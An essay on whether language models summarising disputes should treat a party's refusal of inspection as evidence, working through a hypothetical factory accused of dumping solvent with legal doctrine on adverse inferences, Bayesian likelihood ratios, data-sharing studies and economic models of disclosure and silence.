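# Should language models draw adverse inferences when a party blocks verification?

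## What it means to block verification, and why it matters for AI summaries

An adverse inference is a conclusion drawn against a party because it failed to produce evidence or allow an inspection. English and American courts have drawn such conclusions for about three hundred years, usually after one side in a lawsuit destroyed or withheld something the other side needed. The same reasoning comes up outside court whenever two sides dispute a fact and one of them controls the evidence. Large language models now encounter it when people ask them to summarise such disputes. Verification is blocked when a person, company or state that controls access to evidence (the blocking party) prevents an independent check of a disputed claim.

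In a hypothetical case, people who live along a river say that a factory dumps solvent into it, and the company that owns the factory denies this. A university laboratory offers to take samples on the factory's land, at the drain and in the soil around it, but the company refuses to let the scientists in. Someone then asks a language model what happened. The model has the accusation, the denial and the refusal, but no evidence from the site.

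The company controls access only to its own land. Anyone can sample the river from a public bridge, and if the residents never do, the company isn't responsible for that gap in the evidence. American judges have long made a similar allowance. Livermore, in *Absent Evidence*, quotes a stock jury instruction that permits an inference only when it is "peculiarly within the power" of one side to produce a witness. The inference lapses if both sides could equally well have called the witness, or if the testimony would only repeat what the jury has already heard. Samples from the bridge might show that there is solvent in the water, but they might not show whose drain it came from. Somebody would need access to the company's land to find that out.

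### Four ways for evidence to be missing

Several quite different histories can leave a reader without a test result, and people often confuse them. At the factory they would look like this:

- The evidence never existed. Nobody ever measured what comes out of the drain.
- Someone lost it innocently. The company tested its discharge for years, and then a flood ruined the computers that held the results.
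- Someone destroyed it. A manager shredded the results after the residents complained.
- It exists and the company withholds it. The results sit in a filing cabinet, or the solvent sits in the soil, and no outsider may look.

Lawyers call destroying evidence spoliation. Adams (2012), in *Reconsidering Spoliation*, defines it as destroying or materially altering evidence so that the court or the other side cannot use it, and many lawyers also use the word for failing to preserve evidence. Innocent loss is common enough that American rule-makers covered it in their guidance. EDRM's *Rule 37* is an online copy of the US federal rule on parties who fail to hand over evidence. In the note to that rule, the committee gave the examples of a flooded computer room, a failed cloud service and a malicious software attack. The committee also wrote that even gross carelessness "does not logically support"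 an adverse inference, since the lost files could have favoured either side.

Destroying evidence and withholding it both block verification, and some scholars see no need to separate them. In *Missing Evidence*, the legal scholar Nance (1991) calls both "suppressed" evidence and assumes nothing about motive. (The river that nobody sampled would be "unfound" evidence in his scheme, because neither side has the information.) The difference still matters when summarising a live dispute, because a shredded file is gone for good, whereas the company can open its gate at any time, so its refusal is an ongoing choice.

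The refused sampling is a slightly odd case of withholding. There may be solvent in the soil, but there is no laboratory report because the company stopped the scientists from producing one. A summary could therefore truthfully state that no test has ever found solvent on the site. A reader who didn't know about the refusal would take this as a point in the company's favour.

In real disputes, it is seldom clear which history applies. The Second Circuit's *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), a US appeals decision, arose from an arrest in Yonkers, New York, in which a police officer fired his taser at a man twice. The officer testified that every firing produces a video, that he had seen only the second video, and that the first "had somehow been overwritten." The taser's log showed only one firing during the arrest. The man's girlfriend testified that at the police station she saw another officer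 holding a USB drive and heard that officer say it showed everything the police did and nothing the man did.

The first video may never have existed, the system may have recorded over it, or someone may have got rid of it. The trial judge thought the first firing might not have triggered a recording, or that both firings might have fallen within the same eight seconds of the log. He also noted that the officers had openly testified to two firings, which would be strange if they were covering something up. He declined to tell jurors they could hold the missing video against the police, and the appeals court upheld his decision.

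The list leaves out another possibility, that the party may be unable to give access. In *Societe Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss holding company sued to recover assets worth more than $100 million, which the US government had seized as German property during the Second World War. The government demanded the records of the company's Swiss bank. Swiss law made it a crime to disclose them, and the Swiss Federal Attorney forbade the bank to hand them over. The company collected waivers from the bank's customers, lobbied its own government, eventually produced more than 190,000 documents, and proposed that a neutral expert go through the rest. The trial judge still dismissed the suit. The US Supreme Court reversed the dismissal because the company had failed to comply through inability, not bad faith.

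The government alleged in reply that the company had taken over the assets before the war partly to be protected by Swiss secrecy. The justices did not decide whether this was true, but they agreed that it would matter a great deal if the government could prove it. Likewise, a factory owner whose landlord forbids sampling is in a different position from one who recently sold the land to a friendly landlord to prevent sampling.

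### Two grounds for holding a refusal against someone

The clearest short explanation of why missing evidence should count against someone comes from the American judge Breyer (1982), in *Nation-wide Check Corporation, Inc. v. Forest Hills Distributors, Inc*. A shop chain that had sold money orders for a company called Nation-Wide collapsed owing it about $71,000. To get its money ahead of the other creditors, Nation-Wide had to trace the sales proceeds through a complicated set of bank accounts. One of the men winding up the chain knew about the claim but left many of the business records, including all the cheques for 1974, for a landlord to throw away. He said he wanted to save on storage. The trial judge inferred that the records would have let Nation-Wide trace the money, and Breyer upheld that inference on two grounds.

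One ground for an adverse inference is evidential. Someone who destroys a document they know is relevant to a lawsuit is more likely to have had something to fear from it than someone in the same position who keeps it. To draw an evidential inference is to believe an accusation more because the refusal is more likely if the accusation is true. How much more depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the refusal if the accusation is true divided by its probability if the accusation is false.

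The other ground is a sanction, which means treating a claim as proved to punish or deter obstruction, whatever the refusal shows. Breyer illustrated it with *Armory v. Delamirie*, an English case of 1722. A chimney sweep found a jewel and took it to a jeweller, who did not give it back. The judge told the jury to assume that the stone was of the best quality and to set damages accordingly. Breyer pointed out that keeping the jewel proved it was worth something, but not that it was worth as much as a jewel could be. The judge assumed the highest value to deter jewellers from doing the same.

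Courts usually combine the two grounds. In the money-order case, Breyer described the discarding of the records as "some (though perhaps weak) evidence" that they would have helped Nation-Wide. He then allowed the trial judge to give it extra weight, partly to discourage others from destroying records and partly because it seemed fairer for the careless side to bear the loss. Nation-Wide also had a fair amount of other evidence about where the money went. This approach is reasonable for a court, but it means that the finding can be firmer than the evidence behind it. A language model that learned from court decisions how much weight to give a refusal would learn a weight that includes the penalty as well as the evidence.

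A model that summarises the factory dispute can't fine the company or order it to open the gate, and the company gets no hearing before the model answers. The user asked what happened, so only the evidential ground can justify counting the refusal. Some lawyers would keep punishment away from fact-finders even in court. Nance (2010), in *Adverse Inference About Adverse Inferences*, argues that courts should sharply cut back on inviting jurors to draw these inferences, because judges have better tools for dealing with tampering, such as monetary awards. Deterrence doesn't make the sentence "the factory probably dumped solvent" any more accurate, even if a model with hundreds of millions of users will deter obstruction whether or not anybody authorised it to.

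The Supreme Court justices relied on nearly the same distinction in the Swiss case when they contrasted two older decisions. In one, a court had struck out a defendant's case "as a mere punishment", which was unconstitutional. In the other, a court had presumed that a defendant who refused to produce documents had no good defence, which was allowed. The justices added that the presumption "might well falter" when the party had tried in good faith to produce the documents and failed. This fits the evidential ground well, because a company that truly cannot open its gate will keep it shut whether or not it dumps solvent, so the shut gate is almost no evidence of dumping.

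### Prior probability and burden of proof

An inference from a refusal should start from the claim's prior probability, which is how likely the claim was before the refusal. In *In re B (Children)*, a 2008 House of Lords decision about alleged abuse in a family, Lord Hoffmann said that common sense starts from the assumption that most parents do not abuse their children, though other compelling evidence may quickly dispel it. For the factory, the prior depends on whether the plant uses solvent at all, how often plants of its kind dump waste, and what regulators found there in the past. If the plant uses no solvent, the refusal hardly matters. In the same decision, Baroness Hale saw "no logical or necessary connection" between how serious an allegation is and how probable it is.

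The burden of proof, by contrast, is a rule about who loses if doubt remains. Lord Hoffmann described the law as a binary system with only the values 0 and 1. If the party with the burden fails to prove a fact, the court treats the fact as not having happened. Baroness Hale said that a judge may not "sit on the fence." A party can therefore lose without anyone thinking worse of it. The Swiss company had acted in good faith but still had to prove that it was not an enemy in the law's sense, and the justices warned that the missing records might seriously handicap it. They also left the trial judge free to draw unfavourable inferences about particular events.

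A language model doesn't have to decide a lawsuit, so it can leave the question open or say how likely it thinks each answer is. But its wording can still place the burden of proof on one side without indicating how likely the claim is. For example, "There is no evidence that the factory dumps solvent" places the whole burden on the residents, while "The company has not shown that its discharge is clean" places it on the company.

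### How blocking thins the record

A language model learns from a very large collection of text during training, and many chatbots also search for documents when a user asks a question. Either way, the model's answer depends on what people have written down. If the university scientists had sampled the site, they would have written a report, reporters would probably have covered it, and a regulator might have responded. By refusing, the company keeps the best evidence out of the record. There may be a single line in a local newspaper saying that the company declined. The remaining text consists of accusations and the company's own denials, which a press office can produce in large numbers.

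Research on question answering gives some reason to doubt that models reliably notice when their sources are too thin to settle a question. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes earlier findings that large models tend to answer wrongly instead of abstaining when the documents supplied to them are insufficient. They are also often right without sufficient documents, because they remember the answer from training. In the factory case, a model is unlikely to have learned the answer in training, since nobody outside the company has ever known it.

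*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that models typically chose "not enough information" for fewer than 10% of claims, and often gave a verdict when they should have abstained. The test is limited evidence of how models handle thin records, though, since the search found the matching article for 97% of the claims. The models chose "not enough information" nearly twice as often for claims rated "Pants on Fire", the label for the most blatant falsehoods, perhaps in reaction to failed searches.

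### Ignore, report or infer

A model that does know about the refusal can treat it in one of three ways. For the factory, the answers might run as follows:

- Ignore the refusal, which means leaving it out and giving it no weight. "Residents accuse the factory of dumping solvent. The company denies it, and no independent test has confirmed the claim."
- Report it, which means stating the refusal as a fact and drawing no conclusion. "Residents accuse the factory of dumping solvent. The company denies it and has refused to allow independent sampling on its land."
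- Infer from it, which means letting the refusal change the stated likelihood of the accusation. "The company denies the accusation but has refused independent sampling, which makes the accusation somewhat more likely, though far from proven."

Something close to the first policy is already in use. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that writes out a model's encyclopedic knowledge as articles, includes a fact-checking prompt with three possible verdicts: supported, refuted and insufficient. The prompt tells the checker not to treat silence in the evidence as refutation. According to the paper, a naive checker without this rule treats claims the evidence doesn't mention as refuted, and so labels too many claims false. The rule is sensible for facts that a source happened to leave out, but a refusal is something a company did, and the prompt doesn't account for it. Even a detailed description of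 the locked gate in the evidence could not change the verdict, because it would neither state nor contradict that the factory dumps solvent.

Courts have also used the middle policy. In the taser case, the judge would not instruct the jurors that they could infer anything from the missing video, but he let the man's lawyer discuss it in her closing argument. This policy leaves the inference to the audience, and some will certainly draw it. A user who reads that the company "has refused to allow independent sampling" may well be more suspicious than one who reads "somewhat more likely, though far from proven."

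## How much a refusal to be inspected proves

A summary that calls dumping "somewhat more likely" after a refusal ought to rest on some idea of how much more. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the amount. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the refusal = odds before the refusal × likelihood ratio

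Suppose that before anyone asked for access, there was a 30% chance that the factory was dumping solvent. The odds are then 3 to 7. A refusal with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises them to 6 to 7, a probability of 46%. A ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

### The innocent refusal rate

A company with nothing to hide about solvent may still turn the scientists away. The probability that it does so is the innocent refusal rate, q. A company that does dump solvent has the same ordinary reasons to refuse, plus a wish to hide the truth. Let h be the chance that this wish leads to a refusal. The dumping company opens its gate only if neither the ordinary reasons nor the wish to hide stops it, and the probability of that is (1 − q)(1 − h). Otherwise it refuses, so:

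likelihood ratio = [1 − (1 − q)(1 − h)] / q

This example uses invented values, q = 0.40 and h = 2/3, for 100 factories like this one. Of the 30 that dump solvent, 24 refuse inspection, as do 28 of the 70 clean ones. Dumpers therefore account for 24 of the 52 refusals, or 46%. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.40 = 2.0.

The top of the fraction is a probability and can't exceed 1, so the ratio can't exceed 1/q. If 40% of clean companies refuse, a refusal multiplies the odds by 2.5 at most, even if every dumper refuses. A 30% suspicion can then rise to 52% at most. This ceiling is probably the most useful part of the formula, because you can calculate it without guessing how guilty companies behave.

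The table compares three companies with the same prior of 30% and the same h of 2/3.

| Company | q | Chance it refuses if it dumps | Likelihood ratio | Ceiling (1/q) | Chance of dumping after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 46% |
| Habitual refuser | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.12 | 1.18 | 32% |
| Normally opens its doors | 0.05 | 0.68 | 13.7 | 20 | 85% |

Of the three companies, the habitual refuser is the most likely to refuse inspection if it is dumping, but its refusal proves almost nothing because it would probably have refused even if it weren't. People who ask only whether a guilty company would refuse will get this case badly wrong. People reason better about simpler absences. In two experiments, *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017) found that what people inferred from an event not happening depended on how surprising its absence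 was, as a simple Bayesian model predicts.

### Building the rate from motives

It is easier to estimate q one motive at a time. Say that fear for trade secrets would lead 20% of clean companies to refuse, distrust of the inspectors 15%, and legal advice 12%. If the motives are independent, a clean company lets the scientists in only when none of them applies, which has a probability of 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.88, or 0.60. So q is 0.40. (Adding the percentages gives 47%, which counts companies with two motives twice.)

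In practice, motives overlap. For example, a lawyer may advise refusal to protect trade secrets. In the extreme case, where every company with one of the rarer motives also wants to protect its trade secrets, q falls to 0.20 and a refusal raises the probability of dumping to 61%.

The terms of the request matter too. If the laboratory offers to keep everything confidential and lets the company choose the scientists, the first two motives become much weaker. With legal advice as the only motive, q is 0.12 and the same refusal gives a probability of 72%. The legal philosopher Tuzet, in *On the Absence of Evidence*, quotes a related argument from the American judge Richard Posner that if a party could have obtained favourable evidence cheaply, its failure to present any suggests that it is concealing something unfavourable. In the formula, q is low when an inspection is cheap and harmless, because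 few innocent companies would refuse it.

Livermore draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same variety of motives. A lawyer may decide not to call a witness because the testimony would hurt, because the lawyer doesn't know what the witness would say, or because the lawyer thinks the witness would make a bad impression or add nothing. Unless somebody knows the lawyer's reason, he writes, an adverse inference "is more likely to be wrong than right." He also complains that courts cannot say how much weight to give a failure to call a witness, and suggests excluding evidence whose weight nobody can determine.

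His objection is a reason not to treat the accusation as established, but it doesn't rule out revising its probability. At 46%, the accusation that the factory dumps solvent is still more likely to be false than true. But staying at 30% would ignore the fact that 24 of 30 dumpers refuse inspection, compared with 28 of 70 clean factories. Livermore's complaint about weight is harder to answer, because q and h are seldom known.

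### Credit for consent

Anyone who holds a refusal against the company must also give it credit for agreeing. Of the 100 ordinary factories, 6 dumpers and 42 clean ones would let the scientists in. Agreeing to the inspection therefore lowers the chance of dumping from 30% to 6 in 48, or 12.5%, before anyone has taken a sample.

If refusal raises the probability of dumping, consent must lower it. Dumpers make up 46% of the 52 factories that refuse and 12.5% of the 48 that consent, which adds up to the original 30. So a commentator can't treat refusal as suspicious if they would also have found consent suspicious, perhaps reasoning that the company must have cleaned up first. If both answers raise the probability, the commentator's original figure was too low.

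Under this formula, consent is equally strong evidence that a company is clean for all three companies in the table. A dumper consents with probability (1 − q)(1 − h) and a clean company with probability 1 − q, so the ratio is 1 − h, here one third. The habitual refuser could therefore gain a lot by letting inspectors in, although it loses very little by refusing.

### An attempt to measure it

Psychology offers a rare case in which researchers could count refusals among papers both with and without errors. In 2005, Wicherts and colleagues requested the raw data behind 141 published papers. All the authors had signed a statement promising to share data for this kind of check, but most did not. In *Willingness to Share Research Data Is Related to the Strength of the Evidence*, Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar (2011) then recalculated the published statistics in 49 of the papers. Seven papers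 reported at least one result as statistically significant (past the conventional threshold for ruling out chance) when their own numbers showed that it was not.

Researchers had withheld their data for all seven of those papers and for half of the other 42. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 / 0.5, or 2, the highest possible when the innocent refusal rate is 50%. Learning that an author withheld the data would raise the chance of such an error from 7 in 49 (14%) to 7 in 28 (25%).

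That result rests on seven papers. In *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*, Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2023) reproduced the original calculation and then repeated the study on a larger set of papers. They found no robust evidence that authors who withhold data make more errors of this kind. They also describe three earlier large studies that found no convincing link, although those examined openly published data and journal policies rather than requests to authors.

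Given the ceiling, we would expect a small ratio here. In the two rounds of requests that Claesen and colleagues describe, only 27% and 38% of authors shared their data. If honest authors withheld data roughly as often as authors in general, the likelihood ratio could not exceed about 1.4 in the first round or 1.6 in the second.

Most of the cases also differ from an outright refusal of inspection. Of the 28 researchers in the 2011 study who did not share their data, 13 never replied and 12 promised to send it but had still not done so six years later. Only three refused outright, because they had lost the data or lacked the time to prepare it. The errors were visible in the published papers, and nobody knows what the withheld data contained.

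### Where the calculation breaks

For most disputes nobody has counts like these, so someone has to guess q and h, and a figure like 46% is much less precise than it looks. If one careful person puts q at 0.6 and h at one third, and another puts q at 0.2 and h at 0.9, they start from the same 30% but arrive at 34% and 66%.

The legal scholar Richard Friedman thinks this kind of arithmetic has a limited place in legal proof. Hunt and Mostyn (2019), who defend a modest use of probability by judges, quote his view that Bayesian methods are for the most part "of analytical assistance only", to people who think about and write the rules of evidence, though he added that they help greatly with that work. This seems about right for the factory too. The formula shows which conclusion a refusal supports, what limits its strength as evidence and which facts would be worth finding out. Bad guesses affect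 these results less than they affect the percentage.

It also simplifies by assuming that dumpers and clean companies have the same ordinary reasons to refuse, and that neither considers how people will interpret its choice.

#### Guilt on one point and guilt on all

The company's refusal to let anyone test for solvent suggests, at most, that it feared what the test would find. Nance separates this narrow inference, that someone who suppresses evidence believed it would hurt their case, from the broader one that they know they are in the wrong, and considers the narrow one much stronger. People in the right are often unsure of winning, and some of them hide evidence to keep a court from wrongly ruling against them. He cites a Massachusetts judge who wrote in 1850 that an innocent man under suspicion "may resort to deception" to escape the force of the proofs against him.

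Nance points out that even the narrow inference can fail, because the evidence might embarrass its owner for some unrelated reason. The scientists might find waste left by a previous owner or an unlicensed storage shed. A company that refuses because of the shed isn't hiding solvent dumping, so its refusal counts as innocent on this point. If 10% of clean companies have a secret like that, q rises from 0.40 to 0.46 and the chance of dumping after a refusal drops to 43%. The refusal is no evidence of whether the company underpays its workers.

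#### Counting the refusal twice

Suppose a newspaper reports that the factory "probably" dumps solvent, partly because the company refused an inspection. A reader who starts from the newspaper's conclusion and then adjusts for the refusal has counted it twice. If the refusal doubles the odds of dumping, the probability rises from 30% to 46% and then to 63%, without any new evidence. If a columnist repeats the conclusion and the reader counts the refusal again, the probability reaches 77%.

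It is a similar mistake to give each repeated refusal as much weight as the first. If the company turns away three laboratories under the same written policy, the second and third refusals are nearly certain after the first, whether or not it dumps, so they add very little evidence. A second refusal is rather stronger evidence if it comes after the confidentiality problem with the first laboratory has been solved.

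#### Facts that make the refusal uninformative

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives the example of a cabin in the snow. If there are no bear tracks outside, a bear probably hasn't visited. But if a friend staying at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, there will be none whether or not a bear came, so their absence isn't evidence that no bear visited. Taroni, Bozza and colleagues (2019), in *More on the question 'When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?'*, describe a man accused of attacking a woman who spat on him. Finding none of her DNA on his T-shirt counts in his favour, unless he changed his shirt straight after the incident.

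A company that cannot open its gate is in the same position, and one that adopted a policy of refusing access years before anyone complained is very nearly in it. Either fact pushes both q and the likelihood ratio towards 1. Better evidence can also make the refusal unimportant. If investigators trace solvent in the river to the company's drain, hardly anyone will still need to ask what the refusal implied.

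### "Nobody has ever found solvent there"

The company's defenders can also argue from missing evidence, claiming that there is no solvent on the site because no test has ever found any. Logic textbooks call this an argument from ignorance and usually list it as a fallacy. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue instead that some versions are legitimate reasoning from probabilities and that the standard bad examples are weak, not unsound.

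The strength of the argument depends mainly on how well somebody looked. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, use the example of a drug that has shown no toxic effects, which supports the claim that the drug is safe if the tests would probably have revealed a toxic effect. If a soil test finds solvent 90% of the time when a factory dumps it, and gives a false alarm at 5% of clean sites, a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.95. That lowers the probability that the factory dumped solvent from 30% to about 4%, even without any credit for consenting to the test.

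If the company lets nobody test, however, there will be no positive result whether or not the soil contains solvent. The likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so the lack of a positive test is no evidence that the soil is clean. Stephens makes it a condition of his whole analysis that failing to find something is evidence only for a person who searched.

Hahn and colleagues also consider how complete a record must be before a missing entry counts as evidence. In their example, someone asks whether a colleague called Smith is coming to the staff picnic, and the organiser replies that Smith hasn't said he isn't. This implies that Smith is coming if everyone has answered the invitation, but it is no evidence either way if nobody has. In an experiment with 72 undergraduates, the same form of argument convinced people to very different degrees depending on whether it relied on a library catalogue, a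 train timetable, hospital notes or newspaper archives. Elliott Sober and Timothy McGrew have built similar models for fossils and for omissions in historical sources.

People also seem to consider how reliable a source is. In another experiment, 73 students and staff rated how convinced a character in a short dialogue should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Arguments from a reliable source, such as a research body, averaged 5.58, while those from a weak source, such as passers-by in a television street interview, averaged 3.21. Negative arguments averaged 4.27, only slightly below the 4.53 for positive ones. So readers may well accept "no evidence of dumping" from a respectable source, unless someone tells them that nobody could look for it.

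Tuzet distinguishes absent evidence from negative evidence. Knowing that there are no footprints in the snow is negative evidence, whereas not knowing whether there are any is absent evidence. The sentence "there is no evidence of solvent on the site" can describe either.

His other distinction, between what is plausibly true and what people should treat as true, resembles the one between probability and burden of proof. Rules about what to treat as true can also favour the accuser. In American discrimination cases, a qualified applicant who lost a job to someone of another race can win if the employer offers no explanation. Tuzet suggests that this rule exists partly because the employer knows best why it made the decision. An employer with an innocent reason could easily give it, so few innocent employers would stay silent.

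### Weight and balance

So far this section has considered the balance of evidence, meaning which way it points and how strongly. The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in his *Treatise on Probability* (1921) that evidence also has weight, which is roughly how much relevant evidence there is. A new relevant fact may raise or lower the probability of a claim, but it always adds weight. Legal theorists still distinguish the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* discusses the completeness of evidence separately from its probative value, or power to prove something. *Reasonable Doubt, Robust Evidential Probability and the Unknown* (2023) points out that evidence may support a strong belief and still be defective because crucial items are missing.

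Two factories can have the same balance of evidence but very different weight, and the difference shows in how much a new test would change the probability of dumping. After the refusal, the ordinary factory has a 46% chance of dumping. If a court ordered sampling with the soil test described above, that figure would rise to about 94% or fall to about 8%. Another factory might also stand at 46% after years of inspections with mixed results, but one more sample would barely change its probability.

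Missing evidence favours one side unless it was equally likely to go missing whichever side was right. Some people think instead that it should only make everyone less confident. Di Bello and Urbaniak (2023), in *Gaps in the Evidence*, quote the legal scholar David Hamer, who argues that nobody can know which way missing evidence points, so the possibilities "cancel each other out." They answer with the case of a customer who slipped in a shop and said the floor was wet. The shop had kept only part of its surveillance video and deleted the rest. It had more reason to delete the footage if the floor was slippery, so the deletion makes a slippery floor more probable.

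Hamer's view is right for some gaps, such as records lost in a flood. Di Bello and Urbaniak also describe a murder case in which a man confessed, so the police never checked a tin box for fingerprints. His lawyers suggested that he was covering for somebody else. The police skipped the test out of negligence, not fear of the result, so nobody can infer that the prints would have cleared him. The gap lowers the weight of the case against him but does not change the balance of the evidence.

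The view fails for a refusal because a refusal raises the probability of guilt from any starting point. This is easy to miss in the factory case, where the rise from 30% to 46% looks like a loss of confidence because it brings the probability closer to 50%. But suppose the company had a record of illegal dumping and the suspicion stood at 60% before the refusal. Less confidence would mean a figure nearer 50%, but a likelihood ratio of 2 raises it to 75%.

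Missing evidence can both shift the balance of the evidence and reduce its weight. Tuzet borrows an example from the legal scholar David Kaye, in which a woman concedes that either of two men could be the father of her child but, without explanation, has only one of them tested. Even if the result implicates that man, her case is weaker than it would be if a test had also excluded the other. Whoever judges the case knows less than they could have known, and may also wonder why she didn't have the second man tested.

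A refusal takes away more evidential weight when the blocked check would have been more reliable. Di Bello and Urbaniak argue that more evidence can lead to more errors. They imagine a court that has forensic evidence with 99% reliability and then hears a forgetful neighbour whose word is right 51% of the time. If the court convicts only when both point to guilt, it will acquit about half of the guilty. The fault is in that rule, since a court that gave the neighbour's word its proper weight would hardly change its mind. But the example is still a fair reminder that some lost evidence matters little. If the company had turned away a man with a dowsing rod, the public would have lost no useful evidence, and even a company that dumps solvent would have had no reason to fear him.

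## What silence reveals when the silent party expects to be judged

A company that expects people to hold a refusal against it has a reason to allow verification, and the more innocent companies do so, the worse a refusal looks. The formula in the previous section left out this feedback by treating the innocent refusal rate as fixed. Economists have studied the feedback since about 1980, mostly using the example of sellers who know more than buyers about product quality.

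### Unravelling

Suppose every factory has a cleanliness score between 0 (filthy) and 100 (spotless), and that the scores spread evenly over that range. Each company knows its own score, can prove it for free by letting inspectors in, and wants the public to think as well of it as possible. At first, people assume that a company with a shut gate is average, and score it at 50. Then:

1. Every company above 50 opens its gate, because its real score is better than 50.
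2. The companies that stay silent now lie between 0 and 50 and average 25. People notice this and lower their estimate of a silent company to 25.
3. Companies between 25 and 50 now do better by opening up. The rest average 12.5.
4. The estimate keeps halving until only a company with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by opening its gate.

If people read silence as bad news, all but the worst-placed parties disclose, a result called unravelling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains it with boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may not lie about the number but can say as little as he likes. If he says "at least six", there are exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, the box is empty. Grossman stresses that this works even for a monopolist whose customers have never dealt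 with him, because they can work out his motives without any record of his past behaviour.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may hide data about his product but not falsify it. The buyer does best to adopt what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to reveal everything. Milgrom adds that a buyer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard might infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much. A factory that says only that its discharge is "within legal limits" invites the same suspicion. A denial that nobody can check is even weaker evidence, because buyers in Grossman's model treat a claim that the seller won't guarantee as if he had said nothing.

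If unravelling were complete, no clean company would ever refuse inspection. The innocent refusal rate would be 0, and a refusal would settle the matter. That depends on some strong assumptions:

- Disclosure costs nothing.
- Outsiders can verify whatever the party discloses.
- Everyone knows that the party holds the evidence. Milgrom notes that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."
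- The audience draws the sceptical inference, and the party expects it to.
- The party always wants to look better, and everyone agrees on what "better" means.

### When some parties have nothing to show

In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye dropped the assumption that everyone knows the party holds the evidence. Jung and Kwon developed his model in 1988, and *With a Grain of Salt* (Libgober, Michaeli and Wiedman, 2023) restates it. In the model, a manager sometimes has no information about the firm's value and cannot prove that she has none, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

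Let λ be the probability that a company has nothing it can show. It is easier to work on a scale from 0 to 1, where t is the score at which a company with evidence is indifferent between showing it and staying silent. Two groups stay silent. Companies with nothing to show make up a share λ of all companies and average 1/2, while companies hiding a score below t make up a share (1 − λ)t and average t/2. A company at the threshold is indifferent only if people's estimate of a silent company equals its own score, so:

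t = [λ × 1/2 + (1 − λ)t × t/2] / [λ + (1 − λ)t]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives λ(1 − t)² = t². Taking square roots gives √λ(1 − t) = t, and therefore:

t = √λ / (1 + √λ)

If a quarter of companies have nothing to show, √λ is 0.5 and the expected score of a silent company is 1/3, or 33 out of 100. Full unravelling would make it 0, and a naive reader would estimate 50. In a group of 120 companies, for example, 30 have nothing to show and average 50. Of the other 90, the 30 with scores below 33 stay silent and average about 17. The 60 silent companies therefore average 33.

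| Companies with nothing to show | What silence is worth (out of 100) | Companies that stay silent | Share of the silent who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | almost none | – |
| 1% | 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 4% | 17 | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 33 | 50% | 50% |
| 64% | 44 | 80% | 20% |

A little doubt about whether a party holds the evidence makes it much easier to withhold. When 1% of companies have a genuine excuse for silence, 10% stay silent, so nine out of ten of the silent companies are hiding something.

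In the same example, a company that scores below 33 always stays silent, while one that scores above 33 stays silent only if it has nothing to show, which has a probability λ of 25%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 / 0.25, or 4, the highest it can be when innocent parties refuse 25% of the time. Silence raises the probability that a company scores below 33 from one third to two thirds.

For a physical inspection, λ is the chance that the company cannot grant access, as when Swiss law stopped the holding company from handing over its bank's records. Ignorance is a weaker excuse, because a company that never tested its soil has no report to publish but can still let the laboratory in. If it does, it can expect an average score of 50, compared with 33 for silence. It should refuse only if it fears a bad result much more than it would welcome a good one, as it might if the fines are large.

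A reputation for candour also affects how people interpret silence. *The Kind of Silence* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2022) models managers who choose between reporting all their news and reporting only the good part. Investors value a silent firm more highly if they believe it is candid, since its silence probably means that it has no news. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a refusal is very damaging for a company that normally allows access, because nobody has asked the silent manager for anything in particular, whereas the factory has plainly turned someone away. The model also gives a reason not to rely too much on a good record, since managers who start out candid may switch to hiding bad news, and they do so sooner when news arrives more often.

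#### Rumours about a silent party

Silence also affects how far to trust other sources. Libgober and colleagues model an outside report that is either true or pure noise. If the report is favourable and the manager stays silent, investors trust the report less, because a manager who knew such good news would have announced it. Silence makes an unfavourable report more believable. Better outside news can even lower the firm's price.

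In the factory example, suppose an anonymous post gives the site's score and has a 50% chance of being true. Suppose also that a quarter of companies have nothing to show, and that this company chose to stay silent without expecting the post. The company's silence lowers the chance that the post is true to one third if it gives a score of 80, and raises it to two thirds if it gives a score of 20. A summariser that gives equal weight to an unconfirmed "all clear" and an unconfirmed accusation while the company blocks verification would create a false balance.

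### When opening up is costly

In 1983, Verrecchia proposed a different reason for silence: disclosure may hurt a company, because verification is expensive or because competitors learn a secret. Suppose that every company has evidence to show, and that disclosing it hurts a company as much as losing 10 points from its score. A company at the threshold t gets t − 10 by disclosing and t/2 by staying silent. These are equal at the threshold, so t is 20. Companies that score below 20 stay silent, and each is treated as if it scored 10.

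*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines the two reasons for silence in one model, where each company has a disclosure cost that only it knows. The model reduces to Verrecchia's if every company has the same cost, and to Dye's if each cost is either zero or infinite, because having nothing to show is like facing an infinite cost. The paper also gives an equation for a fixed cost combined with a chance of having no evidence. With a cost of 10 points and 25% of companies unable to show anything, the threshold for disclosing rises from 33 to 44, but a silent company is valued at 34, almost the same as without the cost. More companies hide their evidence, but the additional ones are fairly good, so the average hardly changes.

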